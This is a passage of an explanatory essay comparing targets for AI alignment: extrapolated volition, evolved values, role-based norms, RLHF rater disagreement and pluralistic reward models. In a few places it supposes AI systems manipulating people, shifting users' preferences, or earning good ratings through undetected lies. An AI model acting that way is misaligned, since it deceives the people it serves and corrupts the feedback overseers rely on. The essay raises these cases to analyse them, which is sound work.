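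Correcting for a person's factual errors is easier than correcting for desires they reject. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve must be stopped from hurting others, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become a person without hatred. If the person he hopes to become would be horrified by the killing, Yudkowsky does not count it as part of Fred's volition.

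The machine would make such predictions for all of humanity and act where they agree strongly enough. Yudkowsky identifies three things that should make it more cautious:

- Spread is unpredictability. It may be impossible to say whether you would want a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. You might not want the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now.

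Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear wish of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60 percent. The machine should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but a poor one for filling our lives with them. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

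This target deals well with several objections to copying human drives. People who knew more would presumably not want a machine to indulge an addiction, and inconsistent answers are given less weight. However, the method depends on a procedure for predicting how people would change, which Yudkowsky describes only as "something complicated". Any such procedure needs a standard for which changes are improvements. The order of changes might also matter, since Fred could become a different person depending on whether he first read a book about mercy or one about honour. Someone who has to live with the result may be unable to check it, and Yudkowsky warns that people should not override a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees. He reportedly considered the proposal obsolete soon after he published it.

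A 2026 proposal would start instead from evolutionary psychology, which explains behaviour by how it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. It defines human values as humans' evolved dispositions towards outcomes. These include a liking for flowers, seashores and temperatures of around 24 °C, as well as a sense of fairness. A machine would use these values as information about people and would care about their survival rather than its own, so it would not need to acquire human values from human rewards.

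Evolved values rank only some outcomes. Nearly everyone prefers human survival to extinction, but evolution does not settle how much freedom a society should give up for cohesion. Under the proposal, any utility function that agrees with the clear rankings is acceptable, which leaves people free to decide the rest.

One critic objected that evolution also made people tribal and ambitious. The author replied that people can reflect on such tendencies and treat the whole species as their tribe. When an evolved liking now does harm, as with sugar, the author would have the machine discuss with us what we would want if we knew more and thought faster. This answer is sensible, but it relies on extrapolated volition again in the cases where people most need guidance. The debunking argument also applies to this target. Evidence is another problem, because the author concedes that much of current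 evolutionary psychology consists of plausible stories that are hard to test.

### Norms suited to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target. They attack four theses that they find, in various combinations, behind most work on alignment:

1. People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
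2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

They dispute the first thesis, arguing that people make systematic mistakes and that a preference leaves out the reasons behind it. Ordinary reward functions are also limited because they score each situation on its own. Dinner at a friend's house may matter more to you if you promised to come, but a reward function that scores only the dinner can't account for the promise. Engineers can include the promise in the description of the situation, but they have to know in advance which parts of the past will matter.

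Their case against the second thesis is that an agent can leave some options unranked without becoming easy to exploit. Expected utility theory also places no limits on what an agent may want, so a perfectly consistent agent can have terrible preferences.

Changing preferences are a problem for the third thesis. People adapt to addictive or oppressive surroundings, and the resulting preferences are no better informed than the old ones. A machine that served whatever a person currently preferred might also learn to shift those preferences. Neth raises the same worry about Rob, since changing what Alice wants could be easier than finding her a better hotel.

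Supporters of the fourth thesis often rely on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If every person and the AI system satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that someone has to justify the weights, which means comparing how much different people gain and lose. They add that nobody could compute the best plan for all of humanity, and that no developer who could realistically build such an impartial system has an incentive to.

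Russell is less worried about combining preferences. In his exchange with Gardels, he argues that a machine that adds up everyone's utility automatically respects differences between cultures, because when an action affects only one country, only the values of people there will influence the choice. When people in two countries want incompatible things, he says, somebody has to make a trade-off, whether a machine or the United Nations. He is right that trade-offs are unavoidable, but this does not settle who should decide how much weight each person's preferences get.

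Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour aligning each system with norms that suit its social role. Self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant does, which includes admitting uncertainty about what the user wants and refusing to harm other people. If a user couldn't decide whether to leave a poor democracy for a rich dictatorship, the assistant would help them make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is better.

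The people a system affects would negotiate its norms, which can lead to different results from adding up their preferences. For instance, most users might enjoy a language model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could reasonably have a veto.

One objection is that people may never agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people can run separate systems where the effects on others are small, and that it is easier to agree on norms than on a scale for ranking every possible outcome. They also suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to. The first two answers are good. The third requires predicting what people would accept after fair negotiation, which brings back some of the difficulties of extrapolated volition. Disagreement is most dangerous when a system could seriously harm other people, and in those cases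 they can only hope that the parties will accept minimal safety standards.

With role norms, there is no need to find one true set of preferences, and people can read a norm and argue about it. But norms still need interpretation, because a machine could follow the wording of a rule against manipulation and still manipulate people, much as it could satisfy a badly written guardrail for empathy.

### How developers train language models

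Developers of language models have had to choose a target in practice. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers train a network, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. They can also have an AI system do the rating, or have the language model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles.

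Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that training on human ratings already resembles training on role norms. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, which can differ from whether they would want it themselves. The resulting score is therefore a poor guide to anyone's preferences across the whole of life, and an even poorer one to an inborn reward function.

Raters often disagree. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that the raters who helped train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. In the same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that the company's researchers and its hired raters agreed only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

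An agreement rate of 73 percent can have very different causes. Raters might all share the same standards but each make a random mistake on 16 percent of questions. Or they might make no mistakes but split evenly on 54 percent of questions and agree unanimously on the rest. Asking the same rater twice would distinguish these cases, because raters who make random mistakes would repeat their own answers only 73 percent of the time, while raters who make none would always repeat them. Real raters are probably somewhere in between, since even sincere moral judgments varied from session to session in the kidney experiment.

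AI raters can match human judgment on average and still have their own inconsistencies. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge. With their standard instructions, it gave consistent verdicts in only 65 percent of cases when they swapped the order of the two answers, which should not matter. On clear verdicts, it agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

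A standard reward model treats disagreement as noise. If 60 percent of raters choose answer A over answer B, the usual logistic formula gives A a lead of

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

whether the raters have two settled opinions or one opinion and a lot of careless mistakes. The language model then learns to favour A for everyone. The choices also don't show how much each rater cares. If A is slightly better for the 60 percent and B is far better for the 40 percent, the reward model will still prefer A.

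When raters compare more than two answers, the winner can depend on which other answers they saw. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that pooling comparisons from many raters amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Then A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. Without C, which every rater ranks below B, A would beat B by three votes to two.

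### Keeping disagreement in the model

Some recent methods give each person a separate set of weights instead of averaging everyone together:

r = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each score v rates an answer or action in one respect. Everyone shares these scores, but the weights differ from person to person. André Barreto and colleagues proposed a reward model of this kind for language models in 2025. It learns the shared scores from many raters and can then adapt to a new person. If one user cares mainly about brevity and another about detail, the language model can give them different answers without treating either preference as the correct one.

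*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula for choices made over many steps. The method starts from a list of named values and learns what each value means in a given setting and how much weight each agent gives it. It was tested on simulated firefighters and on route choices in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The road example was difficult because the values were correlated. If the quickest route is usually also the cheapest, you can't tell from a driver's choices whether speed or money matters more to them.

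Giving each person separate weights preserves disagreements that a single score would hide, and naming the values makes the result easier to inspect. But this still reduces each person's values to one weighted sum, which assumes that people can always trade one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that they can. Individual weights also don't determine what a developer should do when one system has to make a single decision for everyone.

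The people who write principles for an AI settle some disagreements in advance. Their decisions are easier to find and criticise than decisions implicit in thousands of ratings, but writing the principles gives them a lot of influence. Some disagreements also remain, since two people who accept the principle "avoid harm" may disagree about whether a particular answer is harmful.

Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, question whether the field knows what it means by aligning AI with human values. They examined 94 papers on the subject and found that most do not define values and instead rely heavily on preferences. In their view, this risks reducing complicated, culturally specific ideas to a choice between two options. They also worry that replacing human raters with AI judges and synthetic data could close off other ways for people to contest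 the values in these systems.

The second worry is more serious than the complaint about definitions, which a developer could answer by saying that the raters are judging helpfulness and explaining what that means. If one AI system writes the answers, another rates them and a third checks the ratings, people who object to the result may have no obvious place to intervene. Ahmed and colleagues add that general-purpose models have too many possible uses for anyone to list them all and reach a fully aligned end state. Developers can still make a model safer, but their point counts against any plan to align a model once and then leave it alone.

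### The continuing case for inborn drives

The alternatives describe what a machine should know about people or how it should behave. Some researchers still want an account of inborn drives because they doubt that either is enough to make a machine care about people. Yoshida and Man's agents could detect a partner's hunger without helping, and a machine could use an accurate model of human preferences to manipulate people.

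Russell would answer that satisfying those preferences is the machine's only objective, so it has no other use for its model of them. Byrnes and others would ask how to give it that objective, since finding Alice's utility in a network would be as hard for an engineer as finding trees was for Turner's engineer. Understanding how the brain attaches motives to learned ideas might help, even if engineers never copied any human drives.

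Ratings also reward whatever makes a good impression, as Hugh's praise did. More consistent raters would not fix this if they all missed the same lie. Byrnes hopes that rewards that depend on the machine's thoughts could fix it.

Knowledge of inborn drives could also improve the alternatives, even if the machine doesn't have those drives itself. It could give the machine a better first guess about what a stranger values, as Sarma and Hay proposed, or help it distinguish what a person craves from what they enjoy.

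How much this matters depends partly on how developers build powerful AI. Language models learn a lot about human concepts and conduct by imitating text, so their developers can ask for a good assistant and get a recognisable version of one before using any reward. Byrnes expects the most powerful systems to learn mainly by trial and error, and so do Silver and Sutton. Such a system would have less human conduct to start from, and its behaviour would depend more on the reward function its designers chose.
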